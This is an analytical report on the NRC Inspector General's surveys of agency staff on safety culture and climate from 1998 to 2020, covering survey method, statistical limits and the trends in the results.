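# The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's surveys of its own staff on safety culture and climate

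## The regulator, its Inspector General and the meaning of safety culture

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear power and radioactive materials. It also judges whether nuclear plant workers are afraid to report safety problems. When it finds that they are, it sends the company a public letter asking for a remedy. The NRC's Inspector General, an independent office inside the agency that audits and investigates it, has asked the NRC's own employees about the same fear. Between 1998 and 2020 the office surveyed them seven times on what it calls safety culture and climate, including whether they felt able to disagree with their managers.

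The survey answers matter outside the NRC because the agency learns about plants largely through what its engineers and inspectors notice and are willing to write down.

### How the NRC is organised

Congress created the NRC through the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics thought the two jobs conflicted, according to *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* by the Union of Concerned Scientists. The Union is an advocacy group that has long criticized the NRC. Five commissioners head the NRC. The President appoints them to staggered five-year terms with the Senate's consent and picks one as Chairman.

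The NRC says its commissioners set policy, write regulations, issue orders to licensees (companies that hold an NRC licence, such as nuclear plant operators) and rule on legal disputes. The Executive Director for Operations (EDO), the agency's most senior career manager, carries out the commissioners' decisions and runs the agency from day to day. The NRC says it has about 3,000 staff and a budget of about $1 billion a year.

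Most of the staff work under the Executive Director for Operations (EDO), either in headquarters offices for reactors, nuclear materials, research and administration or in four regional offices that inspect the plants in their part of the country. A smaller set of offices, including those of the general counsel and the chief financial officer, reports directly to the commissioners. The survey's analysts compare "EDO offices" and "Commission offices" separately. They also treat resident inspectors as a separate group, because these NRC employees work full time at a plant, among the people they inspect and away from their own managers.

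The NRC reorganised its offices in 2026. In *Changes Ahead*, it announced an Office of Advanced Reactors and an Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector, and moved reactor inspection staff from headquarters and all four regions into the second. It said the changes were meant to achieve the efficiencies that Congress sought in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and that President Trump ordered in Executive Order 14300 of May 2025. The reorganisation was complete by 18 September 2026, according to a Senate Appropriations Committee letter (2026) to the NRC's Chairman, Ho Nieh. The offices scored in older surveys therefore do not all match the current ones. The 2020 results, for example, include scores for an Office of Enforcement, but enforcement is now one function of the new inspection office.

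According to the NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector*, one branch of that office supports the handling of allegations about licensees and manages the agency's differing views programme. A differing view is an NRC employee's professional disagreement with an agency position or planned decision. Staff can record one by declining to agree to a document before it goes out (a non-concurrence) or by challenging an established position in writing (a differing professional opinion).

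### What the NRC expects of licensees

The NRC's 1996 policy statement, *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry to Raise Safety Concerns*, resulted from a 1993 review of how well the agency protected people who came to it with allegations. Under the policy, the agency expects every licensee to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", in which employees "are free, and feel free" to take concerns to their own management and to the NRC.

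The words "feel free" matter because they cover more than retaliation. Retaliating against a worker who raised a safety concern was already unlawful in 1996. The NRC could take enforcement action against the company, and the Department of Labor could provide a remedy for the worker. Some people who commented on the draft argued that the agency needed no new policy if it would use those powers. But the law addressed only the act of retaliation, and the NRC was also worried about what it called a chilling effect, in which workers hear that a colleague suffered for raising a concern and keep their own concerns to themselves.

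Reprisal covers harassment, intimidation, retaliation or discrimination against someone for raising a concern or a differing view. The NRC's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-up Inspection Report* (2026) defined a chilled work environment as one in which something inhibits a group of employees from reporting safety or regulatory concerns. By that definition, a workplace can be chilled without any reprisal, for example by a rumour or by a routine transfer that colleagues took for a punishment. Counting proven cases of retaliation is therefore not enough to determine whether a workplace is chilled, and someone has to ask the employees what they believe.

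In a 1996 policy, the NRC suggested that licensees assess for themselves whether employees feel free to raise concerns. For workers who would rather not go to their supervisor, it suggested an open door to higher managers, the plant's quality assurance group, an ombudsman or an employee concerns programme. The policy created no new requirements, and after complaints that the draft was too prescriptive, the NRC stressed that licensees need not set up any alternative channel. But it warned that it could take enforcement action if retaliation showed that a licensee had failed to establish a safety-conscious environment.

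In 2011 the NRC issued a second policy statement, which widened the subject from speaking up to safety culture as a whole. It defines nuclear safety culture as the values and behaviours that result when leaders and individuals jointly commit to putting safety above competing goals. It lists nine traits of a healthy culture, including an environment for raising concerns. Like the first statement, it sets out expectations and does not have the force of a regulation.

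The agency usually responds to a chilled workplace with a chilling effect letter. One recent letter, for example, concerned Palisades, a Michigan plant that its owner, Holtec International, plans to restart. The NRC began a special inspection there on 20 July 2026, after signs of trouble in routine inspections and from other sources. Three inspectors, including the agency's safety culture programme manager, read records, watched people at work and interviewed them.

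The NRC found no violations at Palisades and judged that most personnel felt free to raise nuclear safety concerns. However, it found that employees in the supply chain and quality assurance departments were hesitant to use some of the available channels because they feared retaliation. The NRC added that Palisades's leaders could have spotted these difficulties earlier from information in their own corrective action and employee concerns programmes. The finding about quality assurance is awkward because the 1996 policy had named that group as one a nervous worker might turn to.

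The NRC sent the letter on 13 October 2026 and announced it in *NRC Issues Chilling Effect Letter to Holtec* (NRC, 2026). It did not fine Holtec, but asked the company to tell the workforce about the letter and bring in an independent organisation, experienced in this kind of assessment, to interview or survey enough people "to support meaningful conclusions". Within 30 days, Holtec is to send the NRC a plan that covers, among other things, how the evaluators are independent of the organisations affected and whether the problem extends beyond the two departments. The NRC also wrote that it remained confident the problem would not adversely affect the restart. The intervention is fairly mild, but it sets a standard of evidence. When the NRC wants to know whether people at a plant are afraid, it asks for outsiders to question a broad enough sample.

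No one can send the NRC such a letter. The agency addressed its 1996 policy to employers under its authority, which do not include the NRC itself. Its critics have nonetheless used the same vocabulary to describe it. In January 2018 the NRC circulated among its staff a 100-page study of reprisal and chilling effect at the agency, by Renee Pedersen, who had managed its formal dissent programmes for many years. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) is dated 27 June. Five days later Lochbaum (2018) published *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*.

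### The Inspector General

The Office of the Inspector General (OIG) is the closest thing the NRC has to an inspector of its own. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspector General*, the Union of Concerned Scientists compared the NRC to a police officer overseeing the nuclear industry and the OIG to the internal affairs unit that investigates the officer.

Congress set up the federal system of inspectors general in 1978, after a decade of scandals, and extended it in 1988. The NRC's office opened on 15 April 1989. Its staff audit the agency's programmes and finances, investigate alleged misconduct by employees and contractors, and comment on draft rules. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) says its agents may investigate allegations that NRC managers failed to ensure that a health or safety matter was dealt with properly. In the six months to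 the end of March 2026, the office opened 21 investigations concerning the NRC, completed 11 and issued two audit or evaluation reports on the agency.

The U.S. Code's *Establishment and purpose of Offices of Inspector General* sets out the rules on independence. The President appoints each Inspector General with the Senate's consent, without regard to political affiliation and based on integrity and ability in fields such as auditing, law or investigation. At the NRC, the Inspector General works under the general supervision of the Chairman, who may delegate that role only to the next officer in rank. The Chairman may not stop the Inspector General from starting, carrying out or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena during one. The NRC Office of the Inspector General also has authority over personnel, contracts and budget that is separate from the agency's. Its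 contracting authority is useful for hiring an outside firm to survey the agency's staff.

The Inspector General reports twice a year to both the Chairman and Congress. According to NRC documents, the Inspector General reports particularly serious or flagrant problems at once to the head of the agency, who must send the report to Congress within seven calendar days, with any comments.

Robert Feitel, the current Inspector General and the third in the NRC's history, previously worked as a federal prosecutor and FBI lawyer. According to the NRC's *Mr. Robert J. Feitel*, the President nominated him in October 2019, the Senate confirmed him by 87 votes to none on 4 May 2020, and he took the oath on 27 May. Employees completed the most recent staff survey in February 2020, before he took office, and the report came out at the end of July.

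These protections work well against NRC managers but less well against a President, who can remove an Inspector General by giving both houses of Congress written reasons 30 days in advance. The Inspector General's office makes recommendations and tracks them, but it cannot order the agency to do anything. If managers will not agree to act on a recommendation, the office can take the dispute to the Chairman.

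A staff survey has even less force. In 2020 the Inspector General's office planned to use the results to help choose its future audits, and left the NRC's own offices to draw up action plans "as warranted".

### Safety culture and climate

The survey is based on two definitions that the NRC developed with Willis Towers Watson, the consulting firm that runs the survey. Both appear in a report by the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2020). Safety culture is the "complex sum" of an organisation's mission, characteristics and policies, and of what its members think and do, to the extent that these make nuclear safety and security overriding priorities. Climate is the agency's current work environment, which is "like a snapshot in time" and can affect culture.

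No questionnaire could cover the whole of the first definition. Documents set out the mission and policies, and an observer can watch what people do. A survey adds a record of what employees were willing to tell a contractor they thought in a particular month, which is mostly climate. Drawing a conclusion about culture requires a further inference, which is easier to defend when the same answers recur over several surveys and through changes of leadership.

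According to a footnote in the 2020 report, the definition of safety culture used there is not the NRC's "current and official" one. The Inspector General kept it so that the results would stay comparable with those of earlier years, which seems sensible, since a series is of little use if its subject changes partway through. But it means that NRC staff have answered questions built around one definition while the agency holds licensees to another, set out in its 2011 policy statement. The two are similar, and both put safety first. However, the competition between safety and other goals is explicit in the 2011 definition and only implicit in the survey's, so a good score on the survey would not show that the NRC meets the standard it sets for plants.

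The seven surveys took place in 1998, 2002, 2005, 2009, 2012, 2015 and 2020. The report on the first, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Safety Culture & Climate Survey* (1998), has more than 60 numbered volumes, with separate reports for offices, for divisions within the regions and for occupations such as engineers and lawyers. Four of the volumes are single-page placeholders because too few people in those groups replied. Volume 6 covers the staff of the Inspector General's own office.

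By 2020 the NRC Office of the Inspector General wanted the survey to identify the agency's strengths and weaknesses and to show which attitudes best predicted employees' views on safety and their engagement with their work. It also wanted to compare the results with those from earlier years and, where possible, from other organisations.

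## How the survey is designed, run and scored

The 2020 survey took nearly nine months from the first interviews to the published report. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020), Willis Towers Watson first reviewed research on safety culture and the results of the six earlier surveys. It then interviewed a sample of staff and managers, drafted the questionnaire and opened it to every permanent employee from 5 to 28 February. After analysing the answers, it held three-part workshops in which NRC leaders learned to read their own organisation's results, set priorities and write action plans.

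In effect, one contractor has run all seven surveys under a succession of names. International Survey Research ran the 1998 survey. Towers Perrin bought that firm in 2007 and later became part of Towers Watson through a merger, and Towers Watson merged with Willis in January 2016. This continuity is useful because the contractor can repeat its old questions and compare the answers with a large database from other employers. But it also means that the same people write the questions, choose the benchmarks, interpret the results and supply the software in which managers draft their action plans.

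### Writing the questionnaire

The firm held 13 interviews and four focus groups between 8 November and 9 December 2019. Two of the groups met at headquarters, one in Region I and one in Region IV. The interviewers asked about topics that had stood out in the 2015 results, factors that seemed to predict engagement, and the NRC's current initiatives. They mainly wanted to find out which subjects they should add to the questionnaire and which they could drop.

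Focus groups with a few dozen people can identify employees' worries, but a survey is needed to measure how many employees rank them near the top. For example, focus group participants worried about what the Risk Informed Initiative, which brought new guidance on how staff should carry out their reviews, meant for future oversight of the industry. Most leaders thought it was a different way of working but no riskier. The firm then included the initiative in a list of five possible worries about the NRC's future and asked employees to choose two. Only 18 percent chose it, compared with 64 percent for the budget and 46 percent for the agency's leadership.

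The firm did much less of this groundwork in 2020 than it once had. For the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *2009 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2009), it spoke to 204 people in 34 interviews and 29 focus groups. In 2012 it spoke to 116 people, according to Towers Watson's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission 2012 Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2012), a briefing for NRC staff. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *2015 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2016) lists 26 interviews and nine focus groups. The firm also tested a draft of that survey on a cross-section of employees at headquarters, regional offices and remote sites. The Inspector General's office doesn't describe a test like this for 2020.

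The questionnaire also shrank, from 186 items (single questions) in 2005 to 145 in 2009, 132 in 2012, 127 in 2015 and 80 in 2020. The NRC Office of the Inspector General explained that the agency had already dealt with some of the subjects and that others were no longer relevant. In earlier rounds, the firm had also removed some items as duplicates because their answers rose and fell together. The shorter form may have helped raise the response rate in 2020, but nobody tested this.

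The firm sorted the 80 items into 13 categories:

| Category | What the questions cover |
|---|---|
| Differing Views Processes | Awareness of the two formal dissent channels, and whether they work |
| Empowerment and Respect | Authority to do the job, trust from management, openness to differing opinions |
| Engagement | Pride in the NRC, willingness to recommend it, energy, resources and plans to leave |
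| Human Capital | Recruiting, keeping and developing talented people |
| Management | The style, communication and decisions of senior, office and division managers, and their action on the previous survey |
| NRC Objectives and Strategic Plans | Understanding of goals and plans, and worries about the agency's future |
| Organizational Change | How the agency carries out, explains and paces change |
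| Quality Focus | Whether deadlines or personal and political agendas harm the quality of work |
| Safety Index | The NRC's safety culture, its commitment to public safety and security, and how managers resolve safety issues |
| Supervision | Supervisors' knowledge, communication, decisions and handling of poor performers |
| Training | Availability and quality of training, and chances to develop |
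| Working Environment | Raising concerns, and comfort in talking to different levels of management |
| Workload and Support/Working Relationships | Staffing, priorities, cooperation and teamwork |

None of these categories covers an employee's own experience of reprisal.

The 2015 survey had 16 categories. For 2020 the firm merged three pairs of them, dropped Performance Management and added Organizational Change, a category name it had used in 2002 and 2009. One merger moved "Elevating Concerns," which had its own score in 2012 and 2015, into Working Environment, along with questions about open and collaborative work. The firm recalculated the older results to match, so the category's scores can still be compared across years. However, the combined score might not show a drop in employees' willingness to raise concerns if answers to the other questions improved.

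### Scoring the answers

Most items are statements, and the employee chooses from "agree", "tend to agree", "?", "tend to disagree" and "disagree". The question mark is for people who do not know or have no opinion. An item's percent favourable is the share of respondents who agree or tend to agree. A category's score is the average percent favourable of its items.

For a negatively worded item, the firm reverses the rule and counts disagreement as favourable. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *2012 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2013) includes the statement "The amount of stress I experience in my job seriously reduces my effectiveness." It scored 61 percent favourable because 61 percent of respondents disagreed with it, while 28 percent agreed and 11 percent chose the question mark.

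This method is simple and easy to repeat, but it discards information. If an employee becomes less sure and moves from "agree" to "tend to agree", the score does not change. The treatment of question marks matters more, because they lower the percent favourable even though they count as neither favourable nor unfavourable. In 2012 one item about senior management drew 41 percent favourable answers, 41 percent question marks and 17 percent unfavourable answers. A reader who saw only the score of 41 might conclude that most employees had answered unfavourably.

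The problem is worst for questions about procedures that many employees never use. In 2015 administrative and security staff had unusually low scores, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General noted that many of them had chosen the question mark, perhaps because they do not use the programme for differing professional opinions. A low score on a dissent procedure can therefore reflect fear, disappointment or unfamiliarity, and only the full breakdown of answers can distinguish unfamiliarity from the other two. Up to at least 2012, employees could not explain their answers in their own words because Towers Watson, as in earlier surveys, included no open-ended comment question.

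The contractor calls any score above 50 percent "majority favourable", but the survey has no pass mark. The contractor also warns that some categories tend to score low everywhere, so a raw score can be misleading without something to compare it with.

To protect confidentiality, the firm does not publish separate results for groups of fewer than 10 people, although their answers count towards the agency's total. The cut-off was 20 in 2009 and 2012. Employees state their office, grade, job type and length of service, and they can skip some of these questions. But the firm counts a survey as valid only if the employee has answered at least one of them and at least one opinion question. An employee who gave no personal details for fear of being identified would therefore be left out of the results. The firm received no invalid surveys in 2009, but the NRC Office of the Inspector General gave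 no count for 2020.

### Comparing the NRC with other employers

The NRC's results are usually compared with a norm, a weighted average of the answers that employees of other organisations gave to the same questions. The 2020 report uses two norms. The U.S. National Norm covers 148,326 people, from hourly workers to executives, in a broad range of industries. The U.S. Research and Development Norm has 12,321 cases from research and development work, and the firm weights it to match official statistics on that workforce.

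Neither norm is a sample of regulators. In the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *OIG 2002 Survey of NRC's Safety Culture and Climate* (2002), International Survey Research listed American Airlines, Citibank and General Motors among the companies then in the national norm, and Merck and Shell Oil among those in the research norm. That year the firm also compared the NRC with more than 32,000 responses from a group of government research and technology agencies, such as centres belonging to the Departments of Defense and Energy. This group was arguably the closest match the NRC has had, but it was no longer among the benchmarks by 2009.

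In 2009 the firm introduced a stricter norm, drawn from companies with both strong finances and very favourable employee survey results. It used this norm again in 2012 and 2015 but not in 2020, although the office still listed comparison with "high-performing companies" among its goals. The office did not explain the omission.

A norm can also change between surveys. The NRC scored 4 points above the research norm on Quality Focus in 2012 and 18 points above it in 2015, even though its own score in that category fell significantly between the two surveys. Most of the apparent gain must have come from a change in the norm or in the set of questions that the firm compared.

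That set can be small, because the firm can only compare questions that other employers have also used. In 2012, for example, the NRC scored 67 percent on Training as a whole but 79 percent on the Training questions that had a national norm. Questions written specially for the NRC have no norm. In 2012 these included every question in the categories on formal dissent, elevating concerns, and an open, collaborative working environment. The norms can therefore show whether NRC employees are unusually unhappy with their managers, but not whether they are unusually reluctant to use a formal dissent process, where an outside comparison would be most valuable.

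### Who answered

The office invited every permanent full-time and part-time employee to take part in 2020, as it had in 2015. The response rate has varied a good deal over the seven surveys:

| Year | Invited | Completed | Did not complete | Response rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1998 | 3,013 | 1,696 | 1,317 | 56% |
| 2002 | 2,868 | 1,525 | 1,343 | 53% |
| 2005 | 3,206 | 2,269 | 937 | 71% |
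| 2009 | 3,935 | 3,404 | 531 | 87% |
| 2012 | 3,755 | 2,981 | 774 | 79% |
| 2015 | 3,670 | 2,561 | 1,109 | 70% |
| 2020 | 2,802 | 2,132 | 670 | 76% |

The 2015 and 2020 reports both give 3,981 completed surveys for 2012, which must be wrong because only 3,755 employees were invited. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's original report on the 2012 survey and Towers Watson's staff briefing both give 2,981, which matches the stated response rate of 79 percent. Someone probably mistyped a digit in 2015, and the 2020 report repeated the error.

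The office has accepted widely different response rates as adequate. In 2020 it described a return of 76 percent, slightly below the contractor's worldwide average of 80 percent, as "more than sufficient to provide a reliable and valid measure" of employees' attitudes. It used almost the same words for 87 percent in 2009 and 53 percent in 2002.

### Chance and silence

When two scores differ, Willis Towers Watson tests whether the difference is statistically significant at the 95 percent level. A difference is significant if a gap that large would turn up by chance less than 5 percent of the time when the two groups really held the same views. The NRC Office of the Inspector General describes this as being 95 percent sure that a result is not due to chance, which is a common mistake. The test assumes that there is no real difference, so it cannot give the probability that there is one.

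The report contains no formula, but the standard test for two percentages is easy to apply. In 2015 there were 2,561 respondents and in 2020 there were 2,132. If the score is around 70 percent in both years, the smallest significant change is

1.96 × √[0.7 × 0.3 × (1/2,561 + 1/2,132)] ≈ 0.026,

or about 2.6 percentage points. So a fall from 70 to 67 percent would be significant, and a fall from 70 to 68 would not.

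When a group is small, a gap must be much larger to count as significant. In 2012, 123 resident inspectors and 2,850 other employees answered the survey, and the same formula puts the threshold for comparing them at a little over 8 points. The published results fit this well, since the firm marked a 9-point gap in the score for office and regional management as significant, but not 7-point gaps in several other categories. A gap can therefore be labeled "not significant" just because a group is small, so the label is not evidence that resident inspectors agreed with everyone else.

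The reports also contain so many comparisons that some differences can appear significant by chance. Testing 13 categories in each of 20 groups makes 260 tests, and at the 5% level about 13 of them would come out significant on average even if all the groups held identical views. A single result marked as significant in a table of offices deserves little weight unless the pattern recurs in related categories or in the next survey.

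Significance tests are designed for random samples, in which chance determines who answers. The NRC instead asked all its employees, who decided whether to reply. If those who replied were equivalent to a random selection, the margin would be smaller than 2.6 points, because they made up most of the workforce. No significance test could detect whether they differed systematically from the employees who did not reply.

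Suppose that 77 percent of respondents answer a question favourably and that the response rate is 70 percent, as in 2015. The favourable respondents make up 0.77 × 0.70, or about 54 percent, of all staff. The true figure for the workforce could be anywhere from about 54 percent, if all the staff who did not reply would have answered unfavourably, to about 84 percent, if they would all have answered favourably. The survey alone cannot narrow this range. Its width equals the share of staff who did not reply, so it was 13 points in 2009 and 47 points in 2002.

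The extremes are implausible because a group of a thousand people is hardly ever unanimous, but even a modest difference between respondents and non-respondents matters. If the non-respondents in 2015 were 10 points less favourable than the respondents, the published score would be 3 points too high, which is more than the margin for chance. Non-response is therefore a more serious source of error than chance, though the reports give it much less weight.

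The direction of the error is hard to guess. Employees with a grievance may be especially keen to respond, which would make the agency look worse than it is, but those who fear reprisal may doubt the promise of confidentiality and not take part. This is a particular problem for questions about speaking up, because the fear that the survey is meant to detect could keep people from answering. The office could have reduced the uncertainty by comparing the number of respondents in each office and grade with the number of people employed there, but it published no such comparison in 2020.

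Non-response distorts changes between surveys less than it distorts individual scores, provided that the same sorts of people don't respond each time. If non-respondents were 10 points less favourable in both 2015 and 2020, the published scores would be too high by 3.0 and 2.4 points, but the change between them would be wrong by only 0.6 points. Participation changed much more between 2002 and 2009. On the same assumption, the published scores would be 4.7 points too high in 2002 and 1.3 points too high in 2009, and would therefore understate the improvement by more than 3 points.

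The number of employees invited to take the survey fell by nearly a quarter between 2015 and 2020, from 3,670 to 2,802. Some of the change in scores could come from differences between the people who left and those who stayed or joined, rather than from individuals changing their minds. The survey cannot separate these effects because it does not follow the same employees from one round to the next.

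### What predicts the safety score

In its key driver analysis, the firm tries to identify the attitudes that matter most for safety and engagement. It uses multiple regression, a statistical method that predicts one score from several others. For safety, the firm predicts the Safety Index, a set of nine questions that it introduced in 2015. The rest of the questions in the survey are the candidate predictors.

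In 2020 the three categories that best predicted employees' Safety Index scores were Management (with a coefficient of .38), Differing Views Processes (.29) and NRC Objectives and Strategic Plans (.28). Together they accounted for 73 percent of the variation in those scores. The 2015 report calls the equivalent figures "beta weights", which means that the firm measured every score in standard deviations, a standard measure of how widely scores vary. On that scale, the model predicts that an employee who is one standard deviation above average on Management and average on the other two categories will be 0.38 standard deviations above average on the Safety Index.

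For engagement, the best predictors were Management (.31), Empowerment and Respect (.30) and Training (.30), which together accounted for 67 percent of the variation. The firm then repeated the analysis with individual questions and looked for strong predictors on which the NRC scored significantly below its benchmarks. It called these "areas at risk" and recommended that managers start with them. One question, whether management decisions are consistent with the NRC's mission, appeared on the lists for both safety and engagement.

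The analysis is useful for describing which answers go together. Employees who distrust management also tend to doubt the agency's safety culture, and the link is strong. But the analysis cannot support the causal claims made by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, which writes that safety at the NRC "is highly affected by attitudes toward Management" and that if scores on the drivers changed, the scores for safety would change as a result.

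The main difficulty is that the regression's predictors and outcome both come from the same employees, answering the same form in one sitting. An employee who is unhappy with the agency for any reason will probably give low ratings to management, the dissent procedures and the safety culture alike. That tendency alone would produce strong correlations, even if better management did nothing to improve safety.

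The published coefficients suggest that this overlap is large. If the three predictors of safety were uncorrelated, the variation they explained would equal the sum of their squared coefficients (.38² + .29² + .28²), or about 31 percent. They actually explain 73 percent. The difference must come from correlation among the predictors, which would have to average about 0.7 (1 is a perfect correlation). The same calculation for engagement also gives about 0.7. In 2015 the NRC Office of the Inspector General reported a correlation of .784 between the Safety Index and the engagement index, although the two are supposed to measure different things. Much of what the survey measures seems to be a general feeling about working at the NRC.

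These predictors overlap so much that a small change in the data can decide which ones make the list. In 2015 the best predictors of safety were Empowerment and Respect (.42), Senior Management (.31) and Mission and Objectives (.24), which together explained 76 percent of the variation. In 2020 Empowerment and Respect had dropped off the list and Differing Views Processes had joined it. Employees may have come to connect safety with the treatment of dissent, but the firm had also merged several categories and cut more than a third of the questions, so little can be concluded from the appearance of Differing Views Processes in one year.

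Some of the questions also overlap in content. The Safety Index includes a question on confidence that office and regional managers properly resolve the safety issues employees report to them. This is partly about management, so it is unsurprising that the Management category predicts the answer. Another question in the index, on whether the NRC's culture encourages people to raise safety and quality concerns, is close to the subject of Differing Views Processes.

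Even if the causal link is real, it could run in the other direction. An engineer who sees managers mishandle a safety issue may conclude that their decisions are inconsistent with the mission. In that case, asking managers to communicate the mission better would not help much, since the engineer's complaint is about the safety issue. Also, "safety" in this analysis means only what employees think of the NRC's safety culture and commitment, not how well the agency inspects plants or how safely the plants run.

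The firm could test its interpretation with data it already has. It could take each office's management score from a random half of its employees and the safety score from the other half, so that no one's mood affected both. It could then check whether safety scores rose in the offices where management scores rose between surveys. A positive result would not prove causation, since a reorganisation or a budget cut can affect everyone in an office at once, but it would be much better evidence than a correlation between answers on the same form.

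## What the seven surveys found, 1998 to 2020

Employees' opinions of the NRC improved from 1998 to a peak in 2009, slipped by 2012, changed little by 2015, and then fell more by 2020 than in any earlier interval between surveys. The contractor regrouped its questions for almost every survey, so raw category scores are hard to compare across years. The contractor calculated the changes in this table from questions that appeared in both of the surveys being compared.

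| Survey held | Report | Headline finding | Conditions at the NRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | June 1998, no number | Baseline: half of staff had confidence in senior managers' decisions | Much more anxiety about the agency's future than in 2002 |
| May–June 2002 | OIG-03-A-03 | All 17 comparable categories up, 16 significantly | Renewed sense of purpose after 11 September 2001 |
| September–October 2005 | OIG-06-A-08 | 16 of 18 categories significantly up | New strategic plan, concern about staffing and workload |
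| May 2009 | OIG-09-A-18 | 16 of 17 categories significantly up | Rapid growth ahead of expected new reactors |
| September 2012 | OIG-13-A-15 | 8 of 19 categories significantly down, none significantly up | Fukushima, trouble around the former Chairman, hiring freezes |
| November–December 2015 | OIG-16-A-13 | Two categories significantly up, two significantly down | New leaders, reorganised offices, fear of layoffs |
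| February 2020 | OIG-20-A-14 | All 12 comparable categories down, nine significantly | Smaller workforce, more reorganisation, new risk-informed review methods |

### The rise to 2009

The 1998 survey came at a low point for the agency. Management leadership scored 53 percent favourable in 2002, up 12 points from 1998, so the 1998 score must have been about 41 percent. The largest gain over those four years was 18 points, in a category on the future of the NRC, which included concerns such as job cuts. On that subject, NRC employees were 30 points more favourable than staff at other government research and technology agencies.

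In interviews before the 2002 survey, employees told the contractor that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had revived their pride in the agency and its mission. But some feared that private industry was gaining influence over the NRC and that the agency's power to regulate was shrinking.

Employees were happier with the NRC in 2002 than in 1998, but fewer agreed that its commitment to public safety was apparent in its daily work. The share who agreed fell 5 points, to 76 percent. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, this was the only question on which the score fell significantly.

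The office also worried about a category called Continuous Improvement Commitment, which covered the agency's commitment to public safety, among other things, and scored 8 points below the national norm. This result is less alarming than it looks because only two of the category's questions had a norm, and probably neither was about safety. They appear to be the two that the contractor listed elsewhere as below its benchmarks, on whether colleagues were encouraged to find new solutions and whether they tried to improve their performance.

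By 2005 the gains had spread to most of the questionnaire. The score for communication rose 13 points and the score for the agency's mission and strategic plan rose 11, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2006). The NRC scored significantly above the national norm in 12 of 16 categories and above the research norm in 14. Job satisfaction scored highest, at 84 percent, and performance management lowest, at 46 percent.

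Only two categories, Quality Focus and the programme for differing professional opinions, did not improve significantly between 2002 and 2005. Both had also lagged since 1998, rising 4 points each by 2005 while the score for management leadership rose 20. The largest fall on any single question after 2002 was 9 points, on whether the agency too often sacrificed quality to cut costs.

In 2009, 16 of the 17 categories rose significantly, including Quality Focus, and the mission and strategic plan gained another 13 points. All 17 scored above 50 percent, from 55 for organisational change to 88 for job satisfaction. The NRC scored above both the national and the research norms in all 15 categories that had them, and above the norm for high-performing companies in 12 of 14.

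The agency was then growing quickly because it expected a wave of applications for new nuclear plants. The number of employees invited to take the survey had risen by 23 percent in four years. The growth also created more opportunities for promotion. In 2005 many employees were frustrated because they thought they could not realistically rise above GG-14, the second-highest grade on the NRC's general pay scale. By 2009 that frustration had more or less disappeared from the focus groups.

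The contractor credited much of the improvement to managers, who had followed up the two previous surveys. The agency's growth is an obvious alternative explanation, since people tend to like an employer that is hiring and promoting. Long-serving staff must also have become more favourable, because the NRC Office of the Inspector General found little difference between new and long-serving employees in 2009, as had the 2005 survey. The arrival of enthusiastic recruits therefore can't fully explain the improvement.

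The results for the Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research give some support to the contractor's view. In 2005 the office scored significantly below the agency in 14 of 19 categories. By 2009 it had improved significantly in all 17 categories, and its score for management leadership had risen by 30 points, compared with 10 to 12 for the agency. Growth alone could hardly have produced such an uneven change, so some aspect of how the office was run had probably improved.

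### From 2009 to 2015

The March 2011 disaster at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan slowed plans for new reactors and gave the NRC extra work. When the contractor held focus groups in mid-2012, participants thought the agency had handled the accident well. They were much less happy about recent events involving the former Chairman, Gregory Jaczko, who resigned that year. They also feared that hiring freezes and a heavier workload would reduce the quality of their work.

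Eight of the 19 comparable categories scored significantly lower than in 2009, by between 3 and 5 points. The 5-point falls were in engagement, management, performance management, staff development and the agency's image. All 18 categories that could be compared with 2005 still scored higher than in that year. But the NRC Office of the Inspector General found the NRC above the norm for high-performing companies in only three of 13 categories.

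The overall results barely changed in 2015, although the agency had new senior leaders and reorganised offices and had begun Project AIM, an attempt to forecast its workload five years ahead and plan for it. Focus group participants believed that the NRC was downsizing and worried about layoffs. The agency still scored significantly above the national norm in nine of 12 categories, and 94 percent of answers about understanding its mission and objectives were favourable.

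The two categories that fell significantly after 2012 were Quality Focus and Differing Views Processes, which covers the formal channels for dissent. Differing Views Processes scored 47 percent, the lowest in the survey and the only category below half. The NRC Office of the Inspector General also found that scores on the questions in its new Safety Index were significantly lower than in 2009 and 2012. Scores for supervision and understanding of the mission improved. The declines suggest that confidence in the agency's technical judgement had begun to weaken while most measures of morale were holding up.

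### The 2020 survey

By February 2020 the workforce was nearly a quarter smaller. The agency had changed leaders again and started initiatives meant to streamline its work. These included new guidance on risk-informed reviews, in which staff use risk estimates along with engineering studies to decide which issues deserve the most attention. The survey closed before the upheaval of the pandemic, so the pandemic does not explain the results.

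Scores fell in all 12 categories that could be compared with 2015, nine of them significantly. The contractor had never recorded a larger decline from one survey to the next. Human Capital, the category on recruiting and keeping talented people, fell 18 points to 41 percent, the lowest score in the survey. Management fell 10 points, as did NRC Objectives and Strategic Plans. The smallest falls were in Supervision, Differing Views Processes, and Workload and Support/Working Relationships.

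Scores on several questions about the agency's direction fell by more than the scores for their categories. The score for being sufficiently informed about the NRC's plans dropped 16 points. The score for whether "management decisions are consistent with the mission" dropped 13 points, to 10 below the national norm and 11 below the research norm. Agreement that the NRC as a whole was well managed fell 11 points.

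In 2015, the NRC scored above the national norm for employers in all 12 available categories. In 2020, it scored below the norm in eight of 11, and significantly below in five. It trailed the norm by 18 points in Human Capital and 16 in Organizational Change. Quality Focus was still 9 points above the norm, even though fewer than half of the answers in that category were favourable.

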